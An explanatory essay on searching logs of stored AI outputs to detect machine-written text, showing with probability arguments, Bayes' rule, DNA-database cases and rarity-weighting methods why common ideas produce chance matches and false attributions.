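# Common ideas and false attribution when text is searched against stored AI outputs

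## How a search of stored outputs works and how common ideas mislead it

A company that runs a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) can keep a log of everything the model writes. To check later whether a text, such as an essay, came from the model, the company can search the log for similar text. Researchers call this retrieval-based detection. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof of concept.

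The search compares meanings, so it can find a text even after someone has reworded it. For the same reason, it also flags writing by people who never used the model. Two people can independently write the same ordinary advice, and a model trained on human writing will give that advice too. The search then reports a match, which a reader may mistake for proof of copying.

The query text is the text whose origin is in question, and a stored output is any response in the log. A text's source is the text or conversation from which its writer derived it, if there is one. A chance match is a match between a stored output and a query text that was not derived from anything in the log. False attribution is naming the provider's model, or one of its outputs, as the origin of a text that came from somewhere else.

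### From a text to a score

The provider does most of the work before any search. Each time the model answers, the provider saves the response and converts it into a form that a computer can search quickly. There are two usual forms.

One method uses a word index, which lists the stored outputs that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. The search ranks stored outputs by how many words they share with the query text, giving unusual words more weight. Krishna and colleagues used BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that works this way. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so they took the top-ranked stored output and calculated a simpler measure of its similarity to the query, the F1 overlap. This is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, and it runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words throughout).

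The other form is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

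When a query text arrives, the provider converts it in the same way and compares it with every stored output. With *q* for the embedding of the query text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for those of the stored outputs, the similarity score that decides the matter is

$$\text{score} = \max_{i} \frac{q \cdot y_i}{|q|\,|y_i|}$$

and the search reports a match if this score exceeds a threshold that the provider has chosen. The last step is common to the whole field. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe detectors in general as functions that reduce a text to one number and compare it with a cut-off.

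An unaltered copy of a stored output scores 1.0 and a reworded copy scores somewhat less, so a provider that wants to catch reworded copies has to set the threshold below 1. Krishna and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold also raises the false positive rate, the share of texts not derived from the log that the search still flags. Only the highest score counts, so one close entry is enough for a match, even if billions of others are nothing like the query text.

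### Why search by meaning at all

Most other detectors examine the query text alone and depend on its exact wording. The clearest example is watermarking, in which the provider biases the model towards a secret set of "green" words and word-pieces as it writes, and a detector later counts how many of them a text contains. DetectGPT, which needs no watermark, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns a markedly higher probability to the original than to the altered versions, which tends to be true of machine-written text.

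Rewording weakens both kinds of evidence. Replacing green words with synonyms dilutes the watermark and changes the word-by-word probabilities that DetectGPT relies on. Krishna and colleagues tested this with DIPPER, a model they built to paraphrase whole paragraphs, with separate settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder the content. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the outputs of one small model, GPT2-XL, but only 4.6% after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. Because the rewriting barely changed the meaning, searching a log by meaning still found most of the reworded outputs in their tests. They also had policy in mind, since American and European authorities were then pressing providers to make AI text detectable.

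There was a theoretical worry as well. Sadasivan and colleagues had proved in 2023 that detection must fail as models come to write like people. Their bound, as Ghosal and colleagues present it, uses the total variation distance *TV* between human and machine writing: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of texts, from 0 for identical habits to 1 for no overlap. The chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one is then at most 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2. At a distance of 0.1 that comes to 0.595, not much better than a coin toss. (A later reply by Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the outlook improves when the detector has more text from the same writer to work with.)

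Krishna and colleagues answer that the bound does not apply to their method, because a search of the log does not depend on how human the model's prose sounds. This is plainly right for verbatim copies, since a long passage that reappears word for word in the log is strong evidence of a connection, however natural it reads. The answer is weaker for reworded copies. A threshold low enough to admit a text that only shares a stored output's meaning also admits human texts with that meaning, and there will be more of these the more a model's ideas resemble people's. The search is then limited by overlap between human and model texts, as older detectors were, but the overlap is in content.

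### Two passages

Two invented passages make the difficulty concrete. Each stands for a longer paragraph built around the same idea.

*Passage A:* "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid screens before you sleep."

*Passage B:* "Our street should run a tool library that charges a fee for each loan, and the fee for a tool should fall as more neighbours have borrowed it."

Passage A is generic advice. Passage B combines several specific details: the tools are shared, each loan has a charge, the charge differs from tool to tool, it depends on how many neighbours have borrowed that tool, and it falls as that number rises. Someone who wrote B independently would have to come up with all of these together.

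Suppose the log contains this reply to a user who was sleeping badly: "Go to bed at the same time each night, and put your phone away an hour before you sleep." It shares four words with passage A (*and*, *before*, *you*, *sleep*). Passage A has 10 words and the reply has 19, so the F1 overlap is 8/29, or about 0.28. Despite this low overlap, the two mean nearly the same thing, and a good embedding should give them a high score, as it should for any competent paraphrase.

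A better embedding would not necessarily tell a paraphrase from a coincidence, because two texts can be alike without either deriving from the other. P-SP, the embedding that Krishna and colleagues used, does separate paraphrases from texts that merely share a topic. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09, while pairs of human paraphrases averaged 0.76. But the low-scoring paragraphs had only a book in common. Two sets of sleep tips share a message, so they would count as paraphrases. Even the benchmark paraphrases were English translations of the same paragraphs of foreign novels by different translators, and one translator need not have copied the other.

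Passage B has a different weakness. A similarity score is a single number, so it does not show which parts of an idea two texts share. P-SP averages the embeddings of smaller pieces of text. A stored output that proposed a tool library whose fees *rise* with the number of borrowers would differ from B in little more than one word, and the average would barely change. The search could well report a match because both texts mention tools, neighbours and fees, even though the stored output reverses the unusual part of B.

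### What people take a match to prove

People often read a single match as support for three claims at once:

- **Resemblance:** the query text is like a stored output.
- **AI origin:** an AI wrote the query text, or supplied its idea.
- **Derivation:** the query text derives from this particular stored output.

The search measures only resemblance. The other claims are inferences, and their reliability depends on the idea and on how many of the queried texts came from the log.

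Suppose a school nurse writes passage A for a parents' newsletter, drawing on her own training. The provider searches its log, finds the reply about bedtimes and phones, and reports a match. The two texts do resemble each other, and the software has not malfunctioned. But no AI wrote the newsletter or supplied its advice, and the nurse has never seen the stored output. This is a chance match, and a head teacher who concludes that the nurse used a chatbot has made a false attribution.

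A student may have used AI even if the text does not derive from the stored output that the search returns. If the student got passage A from a rival company's chatbot, it derives from nothing in this log. A provider can search only its own outputs, and people who run open models on their own machines leave no central record. If the student did use this provider's chatbot, the closest stored output may still be an answer that the same model gave to someone else. The accusation of AI use would then be correct, but the document offered as evidence would be the wrong one.

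Even a perfect match score does not prove that an AI composed the text. Language models reproduce some famous texts word for word, such as the Gettysburg Address, an example given by Krishna and colleagues. Once a user has asked a model for the speech, the log contains Lincoln's words, and a later search will flag them as machine writing. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the model's training data and discount any text found in both places. This works for recited texts but would help less with passage A, which has no canonical wording to look up. The provider could search the training data by meaning as well, but then almost any sensible advice would turn up there and be discounted.

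For passage B, resemblance is much better evidence of derivation, provided that the match covers the specific parts. But the match doesn't show who had the idea, because a user may have typed the whole scheme into the prompt and asked for a tidier version. The stored output would then derive from the user.

The person who receives the result may be unable to make these distinctions. Krishna and colleagues recommend that the provider return only a yes or a no, without the matching text, to protect the privacy of other users. This is a good reason, because the matching text may contain details of a stranger's life. But a teacher who gets only a "yes" cannot see whether the match is based on a bedtime or on a sliding scale of fees for borrowed tools.

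### Crowding in the log

Krishna and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, which they called semantic collision. As a log grows, it fills with entries that mean much the same, above all on popular topics. They offer several reasons for optimism. Long texts have many more ways to diverge than short ones. The search compares the query text with one stored output at a time, and the points in a person's essay on a popular topic will probably be scattered across many outputs. Good search systems also check word overlap as well as meaning, which screens out some texts that agree only in substance.

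These arguments are sound for a wide-ranging essay but weaker for passage A, whose two points fit easily into one stored output. Greater length may also help less than expected, since sleep tips tend to appear together and a longer list of the standard tips is still a standard list. A word-overlap score of 0.28 would clear the nurse, but it would also clear a copyist who had reworded the chatbot's answer that thoroughly, and the search is meant to catch such copyists.

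OpenAI said in August 2025 that users of ChatGPT, its chatbot, were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). If each message draws one reply, ChatGPT would take about seven minutes to produce 15 million outputs, the size of the largest store in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues. For planning, they had assumed 5 million queries a day, which gives a log of almost two billion entries after a year. At the 2025 rate, ChatGPT would produce that many in about fifteen hours.

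The number of messages sent per day is probably higher now. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), citing an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, up from 700 million when OpenAI gave the daily count. At the same number of messages per user, that would be about 5 billion a day. This is an extrapolation, and users' habits may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

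Google's figures are harder to convert into a number of stored outputs. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users and that outside developers' traffic to Google's models has reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. That traffic may include the text customers send as well as the text they receive, so it is not a count of outputs.

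How many outputs a provider could search depends on how long it keeps them. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI held conversations for at least 30 days, even when users had opted out of longer storage. They also proposed that a teacher could limit the search to the period when students were working on an assignment. At 3 billion replies a day, 30 days of storage would hold 90 billion outputs. Limiting the search to two weeks helps, but would still leave 42 billion.

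The replies are also spread unevenly across subjects. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the leading uses of ChatGPT, and passage A is practical guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in a million tells someone to keep a regular bedtime and put the screens away. At 3 billion replies a day, the log would gain 3,000 versions of passage A daily and more than a million in a year, in varied wording, and the nurse's newsletter would need to resemble only one of them.

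## What probability theory says about chance matches in a large log

Every output added to the log is another opportunity for a chance match. Let *p* be the probability that a text which derives from nothing in the log still scores above the threshold against one stored output, and let *N* be the number of stored outputs. The text escapes one comparison with probability 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another, the text escapes all of them with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is the remainder:

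$$P(\text{at least one chance match}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

At its 2025 rate, ChatGPT would fill a log of 10 billion outputs in a little over three days. If *p* is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the chance of a false match in that log is about 1%. If *p* is one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the text will have ten chance matches on average, and about one chance in 22,000 of having none. The search is fairly good at the first value of *p* and useless at the second, though both look negligible. After thirty days the log would hold 90 billion outputs, and the chance of a false match would be nearly 9% even at the lower *p*.

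*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, gives *N* × *p* as a simple upper limit on the chance of a match. With a thousand entries and a *p* of one in a million, the chance is at most one in a thousand. The limit holds whether or not the comparisons are independent, and it is very close to the exact answer when *N* × *p* is small. When *N* × *p* exceeds 1, it cannot be a probability, but it is still the average number of chance matches.

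A provider would have to measure *p*, which is harder than it looks. By a standard rule that the National Academies also use, someone who sees no events in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below one in a trillion therefore takes three trillion comparisons without a match. The provider can make that many by running 300 human texts against 10 billion outputs, but the sample still has only 300 human texts. If one human text in a thousand is as generic as the nurse's newsletter, the sample has about a 74% chance of containing none, and the test would then find no matches without having checked any text that generic.

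### Entries that repeat one another

The formula treats stored outputs as independent draws, but many of them say the same thing. Suppose the 10 billion outputs fall into 10 million groups, each containing one answer in a thousand wordings, and a text that matches one member of a group matches them all. The search then has only 10 million independent chances of a false match. With *p* at one in a billion, the chance that a text has any false match drops from near certainty to about 1%. The average number of false matches per text is still ten, because about one text in a hundred matches all thousand outputs in a group and the rest match nothing.

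Which texts are falsely matched depends on their content, because *p* differs from one idea to the next. Suppose that 2% of human texts contain a common idea that matches one stored output in a million, the frequency assumed earlier for the bedtime advice. The other 98% contain rare ideas that match one output in 100 trillion. The table gives the chance of at least one false match, assuming that the outputs are independent draws for any given idea.

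| Stored outputs | Common idea | Rare idea | All human texts | Formula applied to the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 0.000001% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 0.0001% | 2% | 86% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | 0.01% | 2% | almost 100% |
| 1 trillion | almost 100% | 1% | 3% | almost 100% |

At ChatGPT's 2025 rate of output, a chance match for the common idea would be practically certain in under five minutes. As the log grows further, the search finds more matches for the same texts but flags few new ones. The risk for a rare idea grows in proportion to the log, but it starts so low that it reaches only 1% at a trillion outputs.

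The last column shows the error from averaging *p* over all texts before using the formula. This method predicts that a log of 10 billion outputs flags practically every human text, when it flags 2% of them. Writers of generic text are flagged much more often than the overall rate suggests. For the same reason, a false positive rate that stays flat as a log grows is weak reassurance. The search may rarely err, or it may already flag nearly every text that carries a common idea.

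### From a flag to the probability that it is right

A provider's tests show how often the search flags texts that came from the log, and how often it flags texts that did not. A teacher needs the reverse: given a flag, how likely is it that this essay came from the log? Bayes' rule connects the two, but it requires the base rate, here the share of queried texts that derive from the log. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of log-derived texts that the search detects and *f* for the false positive rate,

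$$P(\text{derived}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose *d* is 90% and *f* is 1%, and a school submits 10,000 essays. If a tenth of them derive from the log, the search flags 900 of those 1,000 and 90 of the other 9,000, so 900 of the 990 flags are correct, or 91%. If only one essay in a hundred derives from the log, with the same *d* and *f*, the search flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so 90 of the 189 flags are correct, or 48%.

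The base rate depends partly on who chooses the text to search. It is higher when a teacher queries only essays that already look suspicious, provided the suspicions have some merit, than when a university screens every essay. The base rate can be low even where AI use is widespread, since students may use other companies' chatbots.

The same calculation is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence under two accounts of a text's origin, and here it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, which is the 91% above. Someone who reads the 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent has ignored the starting odds.

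Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and experts make it too. Thompson's *Forensic DNA Evidence* (2012) describes the Nevada trial of Troy Brown, in which an analyst reported a DNA match and said a random person would have a one in 3 million chance of matching. The prosecutor then prompted the analyst to testify that there was a 99.999967% chance the DNA was Brown's. That figure is 100% minus one in 3 million, and it leaves out all the other evidence for and against Brown.

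### An average that hides the errors

A false positive rate of 1% may reflect a high risk for a few human texts rather than a small risk for all of them. Suppose 2% of human texts are generic, and the search flags half of these and no other human text. The overall rate is still 1%, so a provider can truthfully publish that figure, and at a base rate of one in ten, 91% of all flags are still correct.

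How often a flag is right depends on whether the essay is generic. This example assumes that 2% of the log-derived essays are also generic, that the search detects 90% of log-derived essays of either kind, and that people wrote all the other essays themselves. The 10,000 essays then include 200 generic ones. The search flags 18 of the 20 that came from the log and 90 of the 180 that people wrote, so only 18 of those 108 flags, or 17%, are right. Among the remaining essays, the search flags 882 that came from the log and none that people wrote, so every flag is right. A teacher who relies on the 91% average would trust flags on generic essays far too much and flags on distinctive essays slightly too little.

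At a base rate of one in a hundred, a flag on a generic essay is correct less than 2% of the time. Flags on generic essays would also become less reliable as the log grows, because more generic human essays would cross the threshold. If the search flagged all of them, the overall false positive rate would only double, to 2%, but at the one-in-ten base rate a flag on a generic essay would be correct just 9% of the time.

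The main objection to this example is that chatbots may write generic text more often than people do. If 10% of the log-derived essays were generic, there would be 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag on a generic essay would be right half the time. That is better than 17%, but hardly enough to justify disciplining a student. The true rate depends on how often models and people repeat the same ideas, which would have to be measured.

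### The dispute over DNA database searches

In the 1990s, forensic scientists argued over a closely related problem, whether a DNA match means less when it comes from a database search. Police can compare crime-scene DNA with one person they already suspect, or they can search a database and investigate whoever matches. A DNA profile records which genetic variants a person carries at a set of places on the genome, or loci. The random-match probability is the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile.

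In 1992 the National Research Council recommended that prosecutors present only loci that had not been used to find the suspect. The Council's second report, in 1996, withdrew this recommendation, which Urbaniak (2021) says limited the use of good evidence too much. The new rule was to multiply the random-match probability by the number of people in the database. The National Academies justify this by comparing a database search to repeated coin tosses. If someone tosses 20 coins once and all land heads, a one-in-a-million event, the coins are suspect. But if someone repeats the 20 tosses enough times, all heads will eventually turn up, so that result is no longer a reason to doubt the coins.

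Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, argued that the chance that somebody in the database would match is irrelevant, because a court tries one person. The evidence is that this person matches and that the others in the database do not. Each non-match rules out another person who might have left the sample, so a unique match is slightly stronger evidence after a search than without one.

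Balding and Donnelly's clearest example is a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, and the laboratory has made no error, that person left the sample. Multiplying the match probability by the size of the database would make this evidence worthless, because a match was bound to turn up. The National Academies acknowledge that a search of the whole population should settle the matter. Balding and Donnelly also point out that multiplying would let a defence lawyer demand a database search after the client had already matched, and then argue that finding nobody else had weakened the case.

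Much of the disagreement arises because some people ask whether the suspect left the sample and others ask whether anyone in the database did. Suppose a million people could have left it, all equally likely beforehand. The database holds 1,000 of them, the random-match probability is one in a million, and exactly one person matches. The odds that the suspect left it start at about one to a million, and the likelihood ratio is about a million. The odds that someone in the database left it start at about one to a thousand, and the likelihood ratio is a thousand. Both calculations give roughly even odds. The 999 non-matches strengthen the case against the suspect, as Balding and Donnelly claim, but here they raise the probability by only 0.025 percentage points.

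The example also shows that guilt can remain uncertain despite a huge likelihood ratio. The match is a million times more probable if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent, yet the chance of guilt is only fifty-fifty because nothing else points to the suspect. Balding and Donnelly accept this. They hold that the DNA evidence is no weaker after a search, but that the whole case may be much weaker, since a suspect found only by searching may have no other connection to the crime. The dispute continued, and according to *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003), the statistician Stockmarr reached the opposite conclusion in 1999, also using likelihood ratios.

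### Chance matches in real databases

In 1999 a search of Britain's national DNA database linked a burglary in Bolton to a man in Swindon. According to The Justice Gap, he was Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old with Parkinson's disease who lived 175 miles away. His profile matched at six loci, with a random-match probability of one in 37 million. Thompson recounts that police arrested him, although he was apparently too disabled to have committed the crime, and that tests at more loci then excluded him. Howard reports in *UK DNA Mismatch* that an FBI spokesman called the mismatch "mind-blowing".

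The formula makes the match much less surprising. Howard reports that the database held 666,000 people. If the burglar was not among them, a single search had about a 1.8% chance of a false match. Across a hundred such searches, the chance of at least one false match would be about 84%. Thompson cites Balding's observation that roughly two people in the United Kingdom should have had that profile.

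Easton's case was clear because other evidence contradicted the match, but contradictory evidence does not always protect people. Thompson also describes an Ohio burglary whose victim had fought with a short, stout, balding man. Ten years later, a database search matched the burglar's hair to Steven Myers, at odds of one in 1.6 million. Myers was tall, thin and 25, so he had been 15 at the time of the burglary. He spent seven months in jail before a retest excluded him.

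The amount of information in a DNA profile matters as much as the size of the database. In Thompson's examples, a complete profile of 13 loci would match one unrelated person in 250 billion, while a partial version of the same profile, such as one from a degraded sample, would match one in 16,000. The British Home Office reported that 27.6% of matches in the national database between 2001 and 2006 were to more than one person, largely because many crime-scene profiles were partial. The bedtime advice is like a very partial profile because it has only two stock points.

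A second well-known case began in Arizona in 2001, when Kathryn Troyer, a state laboratory analyst, noticed two men in the offender database who matched at nine of 13 loci. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the FBI put the odds of such a match between unrelated people as remote as one in 113 billion, and the men did not look related, since one was Black and the other white. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that a later search of the whole database found 122 pairs that matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. The last two pairs were siblings.

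The search that produced these counts had far more opportunities for a match than the FBI's figure covers. Arizona had 65,493 profiles, and comparing each with every other makes 2,144,633,778 pairs. The FBI's odds were for one particular set of nine loci, whereas the search counted a match at *any* nine, and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13. Schneier's *DNA Matching and the Birthday Paradox* quotes an essay that assumes a 7.5% chance of a match at each locus. On that assumption, about 84 pairs should match at exactly nine loci, which is the right order of magnitude. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the forensic statistician James Curran concluded that statistical and genetic theory predicts such matches.

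The fit is worse for matches at more loci. The same assumption predicts about three pairs matching at ten loci, but the search found 20. Using a single rate for every locus is crude, but relatives are also a plausible part of the explanation, because they share many variants at once. For the complete profile in Thompson's example, the chance that a sibling matches is one in 81,000, about three million times the chance for a stranger. Common descent greatly increases the number of close resemblances, which are what a search looks for, but has little effect on the number of slight ones.

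### When thousands of stored outputs match

Balding and Donnelly's argument assumes exactly one match. A search for bedtime advice in a log of 10 billion outputs should return about 10,000, and the calculation then changes. Let *λ* be the number of chance matches to expect (*N* × *p*), and suppose the search finds *k* matches. Assume, generously, that it never misses a true source and that chance matches occur independently. If the text derives from the log, one match is its source and *k* − 1 are coincidences. If it does not, all *k* are coincidences. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, then gives a simple likelihood ratio:

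$$\frac{P(k\mid\text{derived})}{P(k\mid\text{not derived})}=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k-1}/(k-1)!}{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}/k!}=\frac{k}{\lambda}$$

If the provider expected 0.01 matches and found one, the ratio is 100, which is what the National Academies' rule would give. If it expected 10,000 and found 10,000, the ratio is 1, and the search provides no evidence. Chance alone would usually put the count between 9,800 and 10,200, keeping the ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. A true source would add one match to that count, too few to detect. Even someone who knew on other grounds that the nurse had used the chatbot would have to divide their belief among thousands of candidate outputs.

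The benefit that Balding and Donnelly found in non-matches also mostly disappears. A DNA non-match rules a person out as the source of the sample, barring error, but a stored output that falls below the threshold may still be the source if the writer reworked it heavily. Balding and Donnelly note that missed matches of this kind reduce the benefit. More importantly, the most likely alternative sources of the nurse's advice are her training, a leaflet or a colleague, and billions of non-matches don't rule these out because none of them is in the log.

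Their reasoning does apply to passage B, the tool library with the sliding fees, if the search returns a single stored output that contains the whole scheme. The teacher's question is then about this text and this output, so the number of unrelated recipes and cover letters in the log is no reason to dismiss the match. But the teacher still needs *λ*, which requires knowing how often people come up with the scheme on their own.

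Geneticists can estimate the probability of a chance match for DNA. The variants they use mostly have no known function, so blood donors and paternity cases provide a fair sample of the population. A few hundred people are enough to estimate the frequency of each variant, and because variants at different loci are nearly independent, multiplying these frequencies gives an estimate for a whole profile. The National Academies put the result within a factor of about ten of the truth in typical cases. According to Kaye's *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (2025), their committee found the usual method generally sound, and American courts almost always accepted it afterwards. Some doubt remained about the rarest profiles. Thompson complained in 2012 that the FBI would not let outside scientists test the independence assumption on its national database.

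Ideas have no such rules of inheritance. Suppose that each of the five details in passage B appears in one proposal in ten for a neighbourhood scheme. Multiplying those frequencies gives one in 100,000 for all five together. But if a local newspaper has described the whole scheme, and one proposal writer in a hundred has borrowed it, the true frequency is at least one in a hundred. People copy ideas whole, and a popular article can make a rare combination common within a week. Nobody has measured how often most ideas appear, and the frequency differs between groups. A class that has just read about tool libraries will propose them far more often than the public does.

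Such errors matter more here than with DNA. If a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 million, a tenfold error still leaves a ratio of at least 10 million. But if passage B's scheme is a hundred times as common as the provider assumed, a likelihood ratio of 100 falls to 1.

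## What theory says about weighting matches by rarity

Common ideas cause most chance matches, so an obvious remedy is to give them less weight. Search engines have weighted words this way for decades, and forensic linguists and literary scholars use rarity to judge whether one writer borrowed from another. Ideas are harder to weight because an idea can be rare in the log but common among people, or the reverse.

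### Rare words

Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, traces the usual rarity weight to a 1972 paper by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones. If a collection holds *N* documents and *n* of them contain a word, the word's inverse document frequency, or idf, is

$$\text{idf} = \log_2\frac{N}{n}$$

A word's weight is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random document contains it, so a word found in half the documents gets a weight of 1, and a word found in one document in 1,024 gets 10. If words occur independently, adding their weights is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, though Robertson concedes that nobody really believes they do.

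BM25, the ranking formula that Krishna and colleagues used on their log, combines this weight with a count of how often each word appears. In the version that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) give in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, with the simple idf above, the score of a stored output is

$$\text{BM25}=\sum_{t}\frac{c_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right)+c_t}\,\log_2\frac{N}{n_t}$$

The sum runs over the different words *t* in the query text. *N* is the number of stored outputs, *n*ₜ is the number that contain the word, and *c*ₜ is how often the word occurs in the output being scored. *ℓ* is the length of that output, and *L* is the average output length. The fraction approaches 1 as a word is repeated, so no word can contribute more than its idf. The setting *k*₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and *b* (here not the base rate) controls how much the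 formula penalises long outputs. Theory does not determine either value. Experiments favour a *k*₁ between 1.2 and 2 and a *b* between 0.5 and 0.8, and a common choice is *k*₁ = 2 and *b* = 0.5.

To score the two passages by hand, the table assumes a frequency for each word.

| Share of stored outputs with the word | idf | Words in passage A | Words in passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically all | 0 | a, and | a, and, as, for, have, it, that, the |
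| 1 in 2 | 1 | you | more |
| 1 in 8 | 3 | avoid, before, keep | each, our, run, should |
| 1 in 64 | 6 | regular, sleep | fall, library, street, tool |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | bedtime, screens | borrowed, charges, fee, loan, neighbours |

With *k*₁ at 2 and outputs of average length, a word that occurs once in the output adds a third of its idf to the score, and a word that occurs twice adds half. Passage A shares the words *and*, *you*, *before* and *sleep* with the stored reply about bedtimes and phones. Their idf weights add up to 10, so the score is 3.3. A verbatim copy of passage A would score 14.

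A verbatim copy of passage B, the tool library with the sliding fees, would score 32.2. A copy that replaces *fall* with *rise* reverses the scheme but loses only the 2 points for *fall*, so it scores 30.2. Another output might keep the scheme but change the words: "People on this road could lend each other drills and ladders, paying less per use for an item once lots of households have had it." This faithful paraphrase scores only 1, because the only shared word with any weight is *each*. Rarity weighting misses the similarity because the unusual part of passage B is a relation between ordinary words.

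A BM25 score is not a probability. Robertson and Zaragoza derive the formula from the odds that a document is relevant, then drop the factors that don't affect the ranking. One of these is the odds of relevance before considering the words, which in a log search includes the base rate. BM25 can therefore rank stored outputs well without showing whether the top one is the source.

### How fast a string of words becomes unique

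Word order adds information that BM25 ignores. In 2003 a British court heard Robert Brown's appeal. He said police had invented the record of an interview with him. That record and a disputed statement both contained the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags". In *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, Coulthard (2004) counted the Google results containing progressively longer openings of that sentence.

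| Words in the stretch | Last word | Google results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | asked | 2,170,000 |
| 3 | her | 284,000 |
| 4 | if | 86,000 |
| 5 | I | 10,400 |
| 6 | could | 7,770 |
| 7 | carry | 7 |
| 8 | her | 4 |
| 9 | bags | 0 |

The decline is very uneven. Adding *could* keeps three-quarters of the results, because "if I could" is a stock phrase, while adding *carry* leaves only about one in 1,100. Coulthard explains this using the linguist John Sinclair's distinction between ready-made chunks and free choices. People build sentences from both, and the free choices make a string rare. A long string usually contains several free choices, so nine ordinary words can be unique.

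Coulthard also searched for "For reasons we will give later in the day", a phrase that the judge due to preside over the appeal had used in an earlier case. The search returned seven results, all reports of the same remark. Brown's barrister thought the demonstration whimsical and left it out, but the court accepted Coulthard's other evidence and allowed the appeal.

A string with no matches on the web can still appear more than once in a log of AI outputs. Google searched hundreds of millions of texts at the time. If the figure was 300 million, the rule of 3/*n* puts the frequency of an unseen string below one text in 100 million. The string could still appear up to 30 times a day if chatbots produced 3 billion replies daily.

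Coulthard also says that forensic linguists do not pick an author out of millions on language alone. They usually choose among fewer than a dozen candidates whom other evidence has already singled out, whereas a log search starts without such evidence to narrow the candidates.

### Rare words close together

Literary scholars face a problem closer to paraphrase, because poets alter what they borrow. Tesserae is a free website that compares two works and lists passages sharing at least two words, whatever their grammatical endings. Forstall, Coffee and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling the Scholars*, describe a score that ranks these parallels by the rarity and closeness of the shared words:

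$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{\sum 1/f_1+\sum 1/f_2}{d_1+d_2}$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the frequencies of each shared word in the first and second work, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances between the two rarest shared words in each passage. If two shared words each occur once per 1,000 words in both works and are adjacent in both passages (a distance of 1), the score is ln(4,000/2), or 7.6. If the words are ten times as common, or ten times as far apart, the score falls to 5.3.

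Forstall and colleagues tested the score on the first book of Lucan's *Civil War*, a Latin epic that often echoes Vergil's *Aeneid*. The search returned 23,617 parallels between the two poems, including 62% of those in a benchmark drawn mainly from scholars' commentaries. The researchers then ranked about 5% of the parallels at each score by hand, 1,194 in total. They called a parallel meaningful if its language was distinctive rather than ordinary.

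| Tesserae score | Parallels ranked by hand | Meaningful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 23 | 15 | 65% |
| 7 | 86 | 35 | 41% |
| 6 | 316 | 99 | 31% |
| 5 | 507 | 35 | 7% |
| 2 to 4 | 262 | 7 | 3% |

Discarding every parallel that scores below 6 removes 727 of the 1,003 that are not meaningful and keeps 42 of the 46 that the researchers ranked highest. But 276 of the 425 parallels that remain, or 65%, are ordinary language or errors.

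This test is also favourable because scholars already knew that Lucan drew on Vergil, whereas nobody knows in advance whether the nurse used a chatbot. The hand rankings also depended partly on rarity, because the researchers considered how often a phrase occurred in other Latin works. *Se tollere* ("to lift oneself up") appears in both poems, but also in 82 other texts, so they treated it as ordinary. *How Rare are the Words that Make Up Intertexts* (2020) adds that the studies relying on rare words concern Latin, and that one of them takes its evidence from earlier work on Lucan and Vergil.

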